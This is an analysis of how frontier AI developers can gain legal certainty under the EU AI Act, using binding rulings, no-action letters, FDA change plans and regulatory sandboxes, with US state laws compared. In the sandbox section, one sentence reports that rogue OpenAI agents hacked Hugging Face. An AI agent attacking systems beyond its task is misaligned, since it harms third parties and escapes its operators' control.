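Other clarifications have been much less definite. Some companies' frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, under which they might develop more capable models because competitors have released potentially unsafe ones. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that, at a Signatory Taskforce meeting on 17 July 2026, the AI Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The AI Office therefore does not rule the clauses out altogether, but a company whose rival has just released a dangerous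 model still would not know whether that was exceptional enough. The chapter itself also lets the company proceed only if its own model's risks are acceptable.

The European Commission has listed the parts of the chapter that apply to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. These include the requirement to test a model with the tools it is likely to have. The Commission describes its thinking as preliminary because the technology is changing quickly. Its *Call for participants* announced that the AI Office is also asking experts for advice on "embedded" evaluations of systemic-risk models, so the Office's expectations about testing may change too.

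The experts who chaired the drafting wanted the AI Office to give such guidance continuously, alongside regular reviews of the text. They also recommended allowing emergency updates in very rare cases, which could take effect immediately. The discovery that a common safeguard did not work might justify one. An update in mid-May could force the developer in the timeline to repeat evaluations that were almost finished, because the chairs' statement proposed no transition period for assessments already under way.

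## Can a regulator give a binding answer in advance?

Tax and customs authorities routinely give companies binding answers about transactions that have not happened yet. In the EU, a developer of general-purpose AI can get a binding answer before release only on whether the Commission accepts its arguments that a model above the compute threshold belongs outside the systemic-risk tier. It can get only informal advice on whether its evaluations or security are good enough.

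### What can a developer ask in the EU?

The most direct way for a developer to seek an answer in advance is to ask the AI Office's technical staff, with whom the European Commission expects developers to "informally collaborate". A developer can show these officials a test plan, hear their concerns and change the plan before training ends. But nothing in the Act obliges the officials to reply. Developers file formal documents through a secure platform called EU SEND. The Commission's list of these filings includes notifications, requests for reassessment, incident reports and Model Reports, but no requests for an advance ruling.

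Anyone can also put a question to the AI Act Service Desk through an online form. Experts working closely with the AI Office answer the questions, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* (2025). The same site has a Compliance Checker, which helps companies find out whether the Act imposes duties on them. The Commission's *Legal notice* describes the site's information as general and not intended for any particular company's circumstances, and the Commission accepts no responsibility for it. The notice doesn't mention individual replies to the form, but a developer would be unwise to assume that they carry more weight.

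Signatories of the Code of Practice can also raise questions in the Signatory Taskforce, but few developers would want to describe an unreleased model in front of their competitors.

No answer given through these channels formally binds the Commission. A developer that followed informal advice and later faced a fine would have to rely on the protection of legitimate expectations, a general principle of EU law.

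### When does an assurance bind the Commission?

Under this principle, an EU authority may have to honour an expectation that it created itself. The EU courts usually apply three conditions:

- The authority gave the person precise, unconditional and consistent assurances, and they came from an authorised and reliable source.
- The assurances would lead a prudent person to expect a particular outcome.
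- The assurances complied with the law.

Suppose a developer describes its planned cybersecurity evaluations to an AI Office official, who replies by email that the approach looks sensible. The reply would probably fail the first condition, because it does not state precisely that the evaluations satisfy Article 55, and the official may have no authority to commit the Commission. A reply from the Service Desk would be even weaker, because its staff only work alongside the AI Office. Statements in the Taskforce can also be too imprecise. For example, the AI Office's July 2026 statement on marginal-risk clauses, which CADE reported, gave no company a precise assurance about its own clause.

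A signed letter from the head of the AI Office would be much stronger if it named the model, listed the facts and stated that the Commission considered the evaluations adequate until a given date. A similar letter about classification could still fail the third condition, because officials cannot promise to exempt a model that meets the capability test in Article 51. Whether an evaluation is adequate is more a matter of judgement, so a promise about it is less likely to contradict the Act. Informal assurances are therefore least reliable on classification, where a developer might most want a yes or no.

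The assurance also has to come from the right authority. In *Schenker*, a 2013 competition case, Austrian freight companies had relied on a law firm's advice and an Austrian court's decision about their price agreement. The Court of Justice held that neither could protect a company from a fine under EU law. Since only the Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models, a reassuring letter from a national AI regulator would probably not protect a developer.

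When the principle applies, it mainly protects what a company has already done. The Commission can still change its position for the future, and a company that could have foreseen the change has little claim to protection. An assurance that fails the test can still support a defence against a charge of negligence.

### How do binding rulings work in tax and customs?

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issues private letter rulings, which apply tax law to a transaction a taxpayer describes. Under the 2026 rules in the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025), the taxpayer sends a complete statement of the facts, the relevant contracts and a legal analysis that includes any authorities against its position. An official contacts the taxpayer within 21 days. If the ruling will be unfavourable, the IRS warns the taxpayer, who may withdraw the request. If the IRS issues the ruling, it sends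 a copy to the officials who audit the taxpayer. They later check whether the stated facts were accurate and whether the taxpayer carried out the transaction substantially as proposed.

The IRS can revoke a ruling that it comes to think is wrong. The revocation applies retroactively to transactions the taxpayer has already completed if the taxpayer misstated or left out an important fact, or if the important facts changed. Otherwise it generally does not, as long as the law is the same, the taxpayer asked before acting and it relied on the ruling in good faith. Ezel's *IRS revokes a 2019 investment-tax-credit ruling, but only going forward* describes a case in which the IRS followed this rule. The IRS had reconsidered its own position, so it revoked the ruling without applying the change retroactively.

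The standard fee for an IRS letter ruling is $43,700, though a taxpayer with a gross income below $400,000 pays $3,450. The standard fee was $30,000 until 2021, when the IRS raised it to $38,000. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, which represents taxpayers' interests within the IRS, reports that the IRS gave a decline in rulings as one reason. A higher fee presumably discourages requests, which could lead to further increases. Benson (2025), in *The User Fee for Letter Ruling Requests Is Increased Again*, also counts 117 pages of annual instructions, and the IRS estimates that the paperwork takes 80 hours on average.

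EU customs rulings are simpler and far more common. An importer unsure which tariff code applies to its goods can ask a national customs authority for binding tariff information. The European Commission's *European Binding Tariff Information (EBTI)* explains that the decision generally lasts three years and binds every customs administration in the EU. It also binds the importer, which must use the code even if it hoped for a lower duty. Each application covers one type of product in a real planned import or export, and the importer should include pictures or samples if possible. Finnish Customs' *Binding tariff information* confirms that the decision is free. Customs authorities normally have 120 days from accepting an application to decide.

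If the application was inaccurate or incomplete, the authority annuls the decision from its first day. A decision can also lose its effect early because the tariff codes change or the Court of Justice interprets them differently. *Binding Tariff Information (BTI)*, a page by Revenue, the Irish tax authority, mentions a possible grace period in such cases of up to six months for contracts the importer has already signed. An AI developer whose ruling lapsed would need a similar grace period, because it might have sold its customers a year's access to the model.

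Customs authorities in different countries sometimes disagree about the same goods. According to course notes in the European Commission's *UCC*, they have 90 days to agree before the matter goes to the Commission, which can suspend further rulings on those goods. AI developers would at least avoid this problem, because a single authority enforces their duties.

### No-action letters and change plans

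A company can ask the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, for a no-action letter. The company describes what it wants to do, and the staff may reply that they would not recommend enforcement action on those facts. The letter does not bind the SEC's commissioners, the courts or private claimants. Companies still rely on these letters because the commissioners would rarely want to punish a company for following their staff's advice.

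The staff can also give the letter an end date. In 2017 they let American brokers accept separate payments for research from clients subject to new EU rules without registering as investment advisers. They extended this relief once, announced about a year ahead that they would not extend it again, and let it expire in July 2023. The staff can also stop answering requests. In November 2025 they announced that they would not respond to most requests about leaving out shareholder proposals for the coming season of shareholder meetings, partly for lack of resources.

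The AI Office could probably introduce such letters without a new law. They might protect a company better in the EU than in the United States, where courts very rarely hold the government to an official's informal promise. If the Commission publicly authorised the AI Office to issue these letters, a precise one could meet the conditions for a legitimate expectation, at least on matters the Act leaves to the Commission's judgement.

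The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a problem closer to that of AI developers, because companies keep retraining medical software after it goes on sale. Normally a significant change needs a new application. Since December 2022, companies have been able to ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the changes, explain how the company will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the plan is authorised, the company can make those changes without applying again.

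Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans, and its plan allows it to retrain the software on images from new scanners. The retrained version must find at least 92% of strokes in an agreed set of scans (the figures here are invented). Under the plan, the company can release a version that finds 94% to hospitals at once, but not one that finds 90%. The FDA approves the test and the pass mark, so it doesn't have to predict how well the retrained software will work. The company bears the risk that the software fails the test.

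| System | Whom it binds | What it covers | How long it lasts | How it ends early | Fee and waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US private letter ruling | The IRS, towards the taxpayer that asked | One transaction, as described | No fixed term | Revocation, with retroactive effect if the facts were wrong or changed | $43,700 as standard; first contact within 21 days |
| EU binding tariff information | All EU customs authorities and the importer | One type of product | Usually three years | Annulment from the start if the application was wrong; otherwise it loses effect for the future | Free; normally up to 120 days |
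| SEC no-action letter | No one formally | The plan described in the request | Usually open-ended | The staff withdraw it | Free; no general deadline |
| FDA change plan | The FDA and the company | Listed changes to one device | As long as the device's authorisation | A change outside the plan may need a new application | Part of the device application; the FDA aims for 90 days for the most common type |
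| Acceptance under Article 52 of the AI Act | The Commission | The model as notified | No fixed term | The Commission reverses it if the facts change or were wrong | No fee in the Act; no deadline |

### When too many companies ask

The EU once ran a large system of advance clearance and gave it up. From 1962, companies that wanted an exemption from the ban on restrictive agreements generally had to notify the Commission of the agreement, and only the Commission could grant one. By 1967 it had accumulated more than 37,000 cases. It later exempted whole categories of agreements and closed most of the remaining files with "comfort letters", which were informal and did not bind national courts. These letters were closer to what AI developers get today than to the binding decisions companies had asked for.

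The Commission also learned little about serious wrongdoing from the notifications, since companies that secretly fix prices do not ask for permission. In a 1999 white paper, the Commission counted only nine decisions in 35 years that prohibited a notified agreement no one had complained about. The EU abolished the system on 1 May 2004. According to the regulation that replaced it, notifications had kept the Commission from concentrating on the most serious infringements. Companies must now assess their own agreements, and the Commission gives informal guidance on novel questions.

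There would be far fewer AI rulings, but each would take much more work. If one ruling took half a year of an expert's time, 20 rulings a year would take ten experts, or about a quarter of the AI Office's safety team as it stood in July 2026. The office might manage this if only frontier developers could apply. If the compute threshold came to cover hundreds of models, its best staff could easily end up reassuring careful companies.

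A fee could pay for more staff and discourage frivolous requests, though it would burden smaller developers most. The AI Office could also limit the subjects it rules on. The IRS keeps a list of matters it does not rule on, and may refuse others for lack of resources. For years it limited rulings on corporate reorganisations and spin-offs, then made them easier to get again, according to The Tax Adviser's *IRS renews corporate tax opportunities with letter rulings*.

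### When companies prefer not to ask

American tax rulings have had the opposite problem. Givati (2009), in *Resolving Legal Uncertainty*, found that the IRS issued 1,436 private letter rulings in 2007, down from 5,782 in 1981. Taxpayers filed 30,869 tax cases in court and 79,479 internal appeals in 2007, so a lack of disputes evidently does not explain the low number of rulings. Fees do not seem to explain it either, because requests were free until 1987 and even then the IRS issued only a few thousand rulings a year. Delay also seems an unlikely explanation. Complex rulings could take from six months to a year, but an official contacted the taxpayer within 21 days and could often say what to expect.

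Givati's explanation is that requesting a ruling draws scrutiny. The IRS audited only about 1% of tax returns, but a taxpayer that requests a ruling is certain to have an official look at the transaction. The largest companies in some industries faced an audit every year anyway, but a request points auditors to a doubtful issue they might have missed. Withdrawing the request does not undo this, because the IRS tells the taxpayer's auditors its tentative view. Between 2002 and 2006, taxpayers withdrew about one request in five.

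A taxpayer that asks for a ruling also gets a more expert official, who is less likely to make a mistake in its favour. Because the IRS publishes its rulings with the names removed, it may be reluctant to give a generous answer that other taxpayers could then demand. If a taxpayer goes ahead without asking, the IRS may concede rather than risk losing a test case in court.

Givati probably gives too much weight to the comparison with court cases, since many tax disputes are about past facts that no ruling could have settled. The IRS's own refusals also keep the number of rulings down. Companies will ask for rulings in large numbers under the right conditions, as they do in customs. EU countries issue about 40,000 to 45,000 customs rulings a year, according to the European Commission's *Release of revised guidelines for the Binding Tariff Information process* (2025). These rulings are free,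 each covers a narrow question, and an importer has to declare the goods to customs whether or not it asks for one.

For AI, how far the argument about scrutiny applies depends on the developer. A company above the compute threshold must notify the Commission anyway, so requesting a ruling reveals little new. A company below it may be unknown to the AI Office and could reasonably decide to stay quiet. Both might hesitate to ask about a weakness in their evaluations that officials could otherwise overlook. A developer might also prefer to release its model first, because officials may be slower to restrict a model that millions of people already use.

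AI developers have more to gain from certainty than the taxpayers Givati describes. A taxpayer whose defensible reading of the law turned out to be wrong would usually owe only the tax, with little risk of a penalty. A developer that misreads the rules could face a large fine or lose the right to sell its main product. More developers would probably request a ruling if the AI Office promised not to use a request as grounds for an investigation. The promise would need an exception for evidence of serious danger.

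### A specimen capability ruling

The table below shows what an advance ruling on a model's capabilities might contain. The company, the model and all the figures are invented. Larkfield plans to train a model called Heron with more than 10^25 FLOP, but expects it to be well behind the leading models. It asks the Commission to confirm before training that Heron will not fall in the systemic-risk tier.

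| Term | Content of the ruling |
|---|---|
| Facts relied on | Training compute of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in total; text only; web search and a tool for running code; at most 50,000 tokens of output for each task |
| Test protocol | An independent evaluator gives the finished model 1,000 unpublished tasks in biology, cybersecurity, software and research, with safeguards switched off and the best known prompting methods. The score is the percentage it solves at the first attempt. |
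| Reference level | The leading models score about 80. The ruling sets the limit at 60, to allow for weaknesses in the tests. |
| Predicted score | 48, with a 90% chance of a result between 38 and 58, based on smaller training runs |
| Decision | The Commission will treat Heron as lacking high-impact capabilities if it scores below 60 before release. |
| Condition during training | Larkfield protects the model's parameters with the security controls listed in the Code of Practice. |
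| Dates | Issued on 1 March 2027; expires on 1 March 2028 |
| Changes that void the ruling | Further training beyond the stated total; any new tool; more than 50,000 tokens for each task. The ruling continues if Larkfield repeats the test before releasing the change and the score is still below 60. |
| Effect of ending | From the first day if Larkfield misstated the facts; otherwise only for the future, with three months to comply unless there is a serious danger |

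If the forecasting errors follow a normal distribution, the predicted range implies a standard deviation of about 6 points. The limit of 60 is then two standard deviations above the prediction, so Heron has about a 2% chance of reaching it. If the predicted score were 55 with the same margin, the chance would be about 20%, and a ruling would reassure Larkfield much less. A longer test would barely reduce the uncertainty, because most of it comes from predicting the score of a model that does not exist yet. With 1,000 tasks, chance alone moves the measured score by only about 3 points either way.

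The ruling needs strict conditions on changes because upgrades can add up. Suppose that a new tool would raise Heron's score by 8 points and a larger token allowance would raise it by 7. Either upgrade alone would leave the model below 60, but if the gains add up, both together would take it to 63. Larkfield therefore has to test the whole upgraded system each time. The ruling has an expiry date because people also find better ways to use existing models. A model that scores 48 in 2027 might score 60 a year later with better prompting, even if its developer has changed nothing.

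### Why is this harder than a tariff ruling?

If asked for a ruling before training, the AI Office would have no model to examine. It would have only a forecast of the model's capabilities from a company that wants a low score, and the score would depend on which tools the model had and how much computing power it could use for each answer. Classifying a leather hiking boot for customs is easier because the official can ask for a sample, the material determines much of the answer, and the boot will still be leather in three years.

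Mistakes also have different consequences. A wrong customs code may cost the state some duty, but if the Commission wrongly keeps a dangerous model out of the strict tier, the developer may release it with inadequate safeguards. Annulling the ruling afterwards will not undo any resulting harm. The specimen therefore requires a test of the finished model before release, preferably on tasks that Larkfield has never seen.

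Tax authorities avoid much of this difficulty by relying on the facts the taxpayer states. The IRS applies the law to those facts, and the ruling does not bind it if they turn out to be wrong. The IRS ordinarily refuses to rule where the problem is mainly factual, and it does not rule on hypothetical situations or alternative plans. Under similar rules, Larkfield could ask about one planned training run but not about three model sizes it was still choosing between, although an answer would be most useful at that stage.

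In Heron's case, the factual question is harder than the legal one, which is fairly easy once everyone knows that Heron scored 48 and the leading models scored 80. The specimen therefore separates the two questions. The Commission commits in advance to the legal consequence of a score, and Larkfield bears the risk that its forecast is wrong, much as a company with an FDA change plan does. American tax law has a similar tool in the advance pricing agreement, which fixes the method for pricing future sales between related companies in different countries. These agreements are also expensive, and a first application costs $121,600.

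The Commission could probably issue much of the specimen under Article 52. It could not safely promise to take no action on Heron until March 2028 whatever happened, because the Act's capability test would still apply. Parliament and the Council would have to change the Act to make that promise fully binding. Once the Commission had worked out a protocol and a limit for Larkfield, it could publish the limit and the method while keeping the tasks secret. Other developers could then make their own forecasts without asking the Commission.

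## What does a regulatory sandbox protect a firm from?

In a regulatory sandbox, officials watch a company develop and test its product, whereas an advance ruling relies on the company's own account of the facts. In the EU, a participant that follows the sandbox plan and the officials' guidance in good faith cannot be fined, but it can still face corrective orders and claims for damages.

The EU designed its sandbox scheme for AI systems, which are products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The Act's definition, quoted in *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), refers to "an innovative AI system" and does not mention models. A frontier developer may therefore get much less from a sandbox than a start-up with a single product.

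### How does an EU sandbox work?

The European Union's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* requires every member state to have at least one national sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027. A state can set one up alone or with other countries, or join an existing one that gives its companies equivalent coverage. The Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the deadline by a year from August 2026.

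Only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox in May 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). That was presumably Spain's, since Marcelin cites an August 2025 count in which Spain's was the only one running, five were on the way and 16 countries had announced no plans. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) also described Denmark's as operational. The counts probably differ because Denmark's sandbox began as a programme mainly about data protection law. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that member states compared their experience with sandboxes at an AI Board meeting on 18 November 2026. Many of them may still struggle to meet the new deadline.

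The European Union's *Article 58* requires the European Commission to adopt common rules for all these sandboxes. In December 2025, the Commission's services published a draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), which gives a fairly clear idea of how admission would work.

Suppose a start-up has built a system that ranks job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk. The start-up could apply to join a sandbox if the system was not yet on the market or if the start-up planned to modify an existing product substantially. The authority would consider whether the start-up faced a real regulatory difficulty, how much officials and other companies could learn from the project, and whether the product was novel, mature and of public benefit. The authority would have three months to answer, and the start-up could appeal. Small companies would pay nothing unless the project caused exceptional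 costs, while larger ones might pay a fee in proportion to the authority's costs.

Once admitted, the start-up agrees a sandbox plan with the authority. Under the draft, the plan sets an end date, the project's aims, the safeguards and, where necessary, a procedure for reporting serious incidents. It also describes which legal duties the project covers. The start-up benefits from a complete description, because it could hardly claim to have followed guidance on a duty the plan left out.

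The authority then supervises the work and explains how to meet the Act's requirements. If the start-up tests its system on an employer's real job applications and finds that the system ranks women lower than equally qualified men, the start-up must deal with the problem. The authority can suspend or end the tests if no effective remedy is possible, and must tell the AI Office if it does. Because the system processes personal data, the data protection authority also takes part.

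Article 59 is an exception to the general approach because it relaxes a rule, allowing some projects in the public interest, for instance in health care, to reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the data must be necessary for the project, and the participant must keep it secure, share it with no one outside and delete it afterwards.

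At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the participant's activities and their results. On request, it also provides written proof of the activities completed successfully. Regulators and the bodies that certify high-risk systems must take both documents "positively into account", to speed up certification to a reasonable extent. But under the draft rules, leaving a sandbox creates no presumption of conformity and does not count as approval to sell the product. The start-up would have useful evidence, but an official could still find that its system broke the rules.

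### How much is the immunity from fines worth?

The protection also covers fines under laws other than the AI Act if the authority that enforces the other law, such as the data protection authority, actively supervised the system and gave guidance on how to comply with that law. This protection appears to depend on the same good faith, although the Act's sentence about other authorities does not repeat the condition.

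Before release, however, many companies face little risk of fines. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out that Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system or model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A start-up that tests its ranking system on old applications in its own office therefore gains little from the immunity unless it also lets an employer use the system to choose among real applicants.

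Because the high-risk duties have been postponed to December 2027, authorities cannot yet fine a start-up for breaching them, which further reduces the value of a sandbox's protection for now. A start-up that enters a sandbox today gets advice, and perhaps an exit report that will help later.

The Regulatory Review reports criticism that participants' continuing liability for damage could deter companies from joining. It might, but removing that liability would be worse for the public. Someone who lost a job offer because of an experiment would bear the loss without having chosen to take part. Participants would also lose one reason to take care on points that the officials had overlooked.

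This matters more for the most capable systems, because their tests can affect people far outside the sandbox. Uuk's newsletter mentions that rogue OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If something similar happened during a sandbox test, the participant might avoid a fine under the AI Act but would still face the victim's claim for damages.

### Does the relief reach the systemic-risk duties?

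The 2026 amendments allow but do not require the AI Office to run an EU-level sandbox. The law firm CMS, writing about the Commission's proposal, expected this sandbox to operate from 2028, but the final text sets no date. The Commission's draft rules predate the amendments and do not specifically mention an AI Office sandbox, so they would need at least some revision.

The AI Office's sandbox would be for systems that the Office supervises under Article 75(1). These include systems built on a general-purpose model that the provider, or another company in the same group, developed, with exceptions such as systems related to medical devices or used in critical infrastructure. They also include systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. OpenAI could apply with a new version of ChatGPT, while a start-up that built a legal assistant on OpenAI's model would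 normally go to a national sandbox.

Smaller companies get priority, including start-ups and "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees. This is an odd fit because few companies of that size develop both a general-purpose model and the product built on it. Large developers are the most likely to qualify, but they would have the lowest priority.

A developer could argue that this sandbox would also protect it from fines over its model. Article 57 rules out administrative fines "for infringements of this Regulation", which on its face includes a breach of Article 55. The amendments also put the AI Office in place of the national authority, where relevant. The AI Office would then give guidance on the product while the Commission, of which it is part, enforced the duties on the model inside it.

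The relief is better read as covering only the duties on AI systems, not those on models. Article 57(3a), which allows the AI Office to set up a sandbox, covers AI systems under Article 75(1), and nothing in the amendments extends it to the duties on models. The Omnibus's recitals also distinguish the AI Office's supervision of systems from the Commission's exclusive powers over models. The argument for extending the relief to models would be weaker still in a national sandbox, because national authorities do not enforce the duties on models and so cannot give authoritative guidance about them.

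Suppose a developer tests a new coding agent in the AI Office's sandbox, and officials approve how the developer warns users and limits the agent's access to their files. That approval should protect the developer from a fine over the system. But the Commission could still fine the developer under Article 101 if it later found that the developer had not properly tested the underlying model for cyberattack skills. Any guidance from officials on those tests would be no stronger a defence than advice from an ordinary meeting.

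The exit report would also be less useful for a model than for a high-risk system, because general-purpose models do not go through the certification procedure that the report is meant to speed up. With the developer's agreement, the Commission can read the report and must take it into account as appropriate. The report might make officials more confident in the developer's methods, but the Act attaches no particular legal consequence to it.

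Sandboxes also end too early to cover many capability-triggered duties. Article 57 provides only for testing before release, but the systemic-risk duties continue for as long as the model is on the market.

A sandbox for models could be useful before release, when developers know least about what their models can do. But it is not settled whether the duties apply then. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could cite this and Article 2(8) to argue that it has no duties during training, but relying on that argument would be unwise because the Commission expects risk management from the start of pre-training.

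If legislators extended the scheme to models, a developer and the AI Office could agree a plan before training began. The developer might promise security controls from the first day, tests for dangerous capabilities after each quarter of the run, and a pause if any score passed a set level. If officials decided halfway through that the tests were too weak, they could demand better ones but could not fine the developer for the first half of the run. The AI Office would also learn about the model months before release. But each model would take a lot of the Office's time, and the developer would still be uncertain about everything after release.

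### What does the evidence show?

The best-known evidence comes from finance, where Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened a sandbox in 2016 for companies to test new products on a small number of customers. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), by Giulio Cornelli and co-authors, examines the participants' fundraising. Because the FCA admitted companies in groups, the study could compare those that had already entered with those that would enter later. It also compared participants with similar companies that never took part.

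After entering the sandbox, companies raised about 15% more capital, and their chance of raising any rose by half, so a 10% chance, for example, would become 15%. The researchers suggest that investors learned more about companies the regulator had examined, and that the sandbox reduced the cost and uncertainty of complying with the rules.

The comparison with later entrants is more convincing because the FCA selected those companies too. But entry was not randomised, and companies may have applied when they were about to seek investment anyway.

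The Future of Life Institute gives a far larger figure, saying that companies that completed successful tests in the FCA's sandbox received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. Much of that figure probably reflects selection, because the FCA chose promising applicants and the comparison left out those whose tests failed. Cornelli's estimate is a better guide to the sandbox's own effect.

Money raised measures investors' confidence, not safety. An investor may back a company because it is likely to get its product approved quickly, whether or not the product is good for customers. To learn about safety, researchers would have to compare complaints, losses or accidents among participants with those among similar companies outside the sandbox.

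The finding also does not transfer easily to frontier AI. Many financial companies cannot trade without the FCA's authorisation, and the Future of Life Institute reports that the sandbox cut the average time to get it by 40%. Developers of general-purpose models need no such authorisation in the EU, so a sandbox has no comparable delay to shorten. The largest of them also have little trouble attracting investors.

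Spain's AI sandbox is closer to the subject but offers little evidence of results. It opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, according to Marcelin, and the Spanish authority drew on the experience to publish compliance guidelines in December 2025. The guidelines benefit other companies, but they do not evaluate whether the 12 systems became safer. Even a careful evaluation would be weak evidence, because there were so few systems and the authorities had selected them all. It also could not measure the effect of immunity from fines for breaching high-risk duties, because those duties do not apply yet.

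More evidence should follow, since national authorities must publish annual reports, or at least abstracts of them, on results, incidents and lessons. The reports would be more useful if every authority recorded the same things, such as how many serious faults it found and how many the participants fixed before release.

### Is it better to waive a rule or suspend the fine?

In the EU's sandboxes, the AI Act's rules generally still apply, and the authorities waive only the fines. Some American and British schemes let officials waive the rule itself. The difference matters when other people need to know that the company is acting lawfully. For example, if the law allows only doctors to renew prescriptions, protection from fines is not enough for a company whose AI renews them without a doctor, because a pharmacist may refuse to hand over the medicine unless the prescription is valid.

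Utah has tried something close to this under a 2024 law, which lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with a company. The agreement can give the company time to correct a breach before the state penalises it, reduce fines, or set other terms for the product it covers. In January 2026 Utah announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for common medicines without a doctor approving each one. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine.

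Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act creates a regulatory sandbox. The state can waive specified licensing and other rules while a company tests its system, and neither the attorney general nor state agencies may punish the company for breaching the waived rules. The state cannot waive the Act's own prohibitions, such as the ban on systems intended to encourage people to harm themselves. Outside the sandbox, the Act gives companies a separate defence if they follow a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

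At the federal level, IAPP's *Global AI Sandboxes* notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan supports AI sandboxes nationwide. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would let companies ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal regulations. The agency responsible for a regulation would review the request, but the White House office could overrule a refusal on appeal. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends, Cruz would have to start again with a new one, which could be difficult for a Republican since, according to Uuk, the Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms.

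The British government's proposed AI Growth Lab would let companies test AI under temporarily relaxed rules in areas such as health care and transport. The government suggested that some protections, including fundamental rights and workers' rights, should not be relaxed. Companies would need a licence, and officials could stop the tests and impose fines if a company broke the licence's terms.

| Scheme | Relief | Time limit | Status |
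|---|---|---|---|
| EU national sandboxes | No administrative fines under the AI Act, on conditions | As agreed in the plan | One in operation in May 2026; deadline 2 August 2027 |
| Utah mitigation agreements | Time to correct breaches, lower fines or other agreed terms | 12 months, with one extension of 12 months | In use; a 2025 law extended the programme to July 2027 |
| Texas sandbox | Waiver of specified state rules and of penalties for breaching them | 36 months, or longer for good cause | Law in force since 1 January 2026 |
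| Cruz's SANDBOX Act | Waiver or modification of federal regulations | Two years, renewable up to ten in total | Bill introduced in September 2025; lapses in January 2027 unless passed |
| UK AI Growth Lab | Temporary changes to selected rules | Not fixed in the proposal | Proposal of October 2025; needs legislation to change statutory rules |

A waiver suits a clear rule that blocks a particular product. It is a poor fit for the systemic-risk duties, because developers need to know whether their planned evaluations and security are good enough, rather than permission to skip them. The EU's form of relief would be better to extend to frontier models, because suspending fines while officials give guidance addresses that uncertainty and leaves the duties in place. The American schemes would also do little for frontier developers, since Cruz's bill concerns federal regulations and the Utah and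 Texas schemes cannot waive other states' laws.

Waivers may become more common in Europe outside the AI Act. On 4 December 2026 member states agreed common principles for sandboxes in all fields, under which companies may receive temporary exemptions from specific rules (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). The Commission had proposed these principles in September. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The proposal is a non-binding recommendation, so it cannot exempt anyone from the AI Act.

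### Do sandboxes favour chosen firms?

A participant gets private advice from its regulator and perhaps a head start over its competitors. Officials who chose a project and spent a year helping it may find it hard to admit that the product is unsafe. Critics quoted by The Regulatory Review say that a sandbox can make companies appear legitimate without dealing with wider risks. They also say that small companies may lack the legal staff to apply, even when entry is free.

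The EU's draft rules partly address this with common selection criteria, a right of appeal and free entry for small companies. Authorities would also have to publish compliance tools developed in a sandbox, such as tests and benchmarks, if these are relevant and involve no one else's intellectual property. But the public sees an exit report only if both the participant and the authority agree, so a competitor may never learn what advice the participant received. Marcelin also warns that companies may pick the country with the most lenient sandbox. Common rules would reduce the differences between countries, but a well-staffed authority will still supervise more closely than one with two or three officials.

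In Utah, an applicant must show that the likely benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks of lighter enforcement, and that it has a plan to monitor those risks. Texas requires participants to report every quarter, and the department that runs the sandbox reports to the legislature each year. These reports help legislators judge the schemes, though much of the information comes from companies that want to keep their privileges.

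Cruz's bill looks the most open to favouritism, because a political office could overrule the agency that knows the rule and its purpose. Participants would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours, but only after the office had decided whom to admit. The British proposal left open whether the government or individual regulators would run the Growth Lab. If the regulators ran it, decisions would draw on their expertise, but a company might need several of them to agree.

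For frontier models, the AI Office could avoid much of the selection problem. Only a few companies develop these models, so if the law allowed a sandbox for them, the Office could offer each company the same published terms. It would then mainly have to guard against becoming too close to developers whose staff know more about the models than its officials do.

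## What certainty do American laws and proposals offer frontier developers?

The United States has no federal statute comparable to the AI Act. Frontier developers face a few state laws that are fairly easy to plan for and, since June 2026, a federal review before release that is harder to plan for. The American debate about safe harbours is more about lawsuits than fines, because people harmed with the help of an AI model may be able to sue its developer under ordinary state negligence or product liability law.

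### State laws triggered by compute and revenue

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

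New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires a published framework, but it allows only 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

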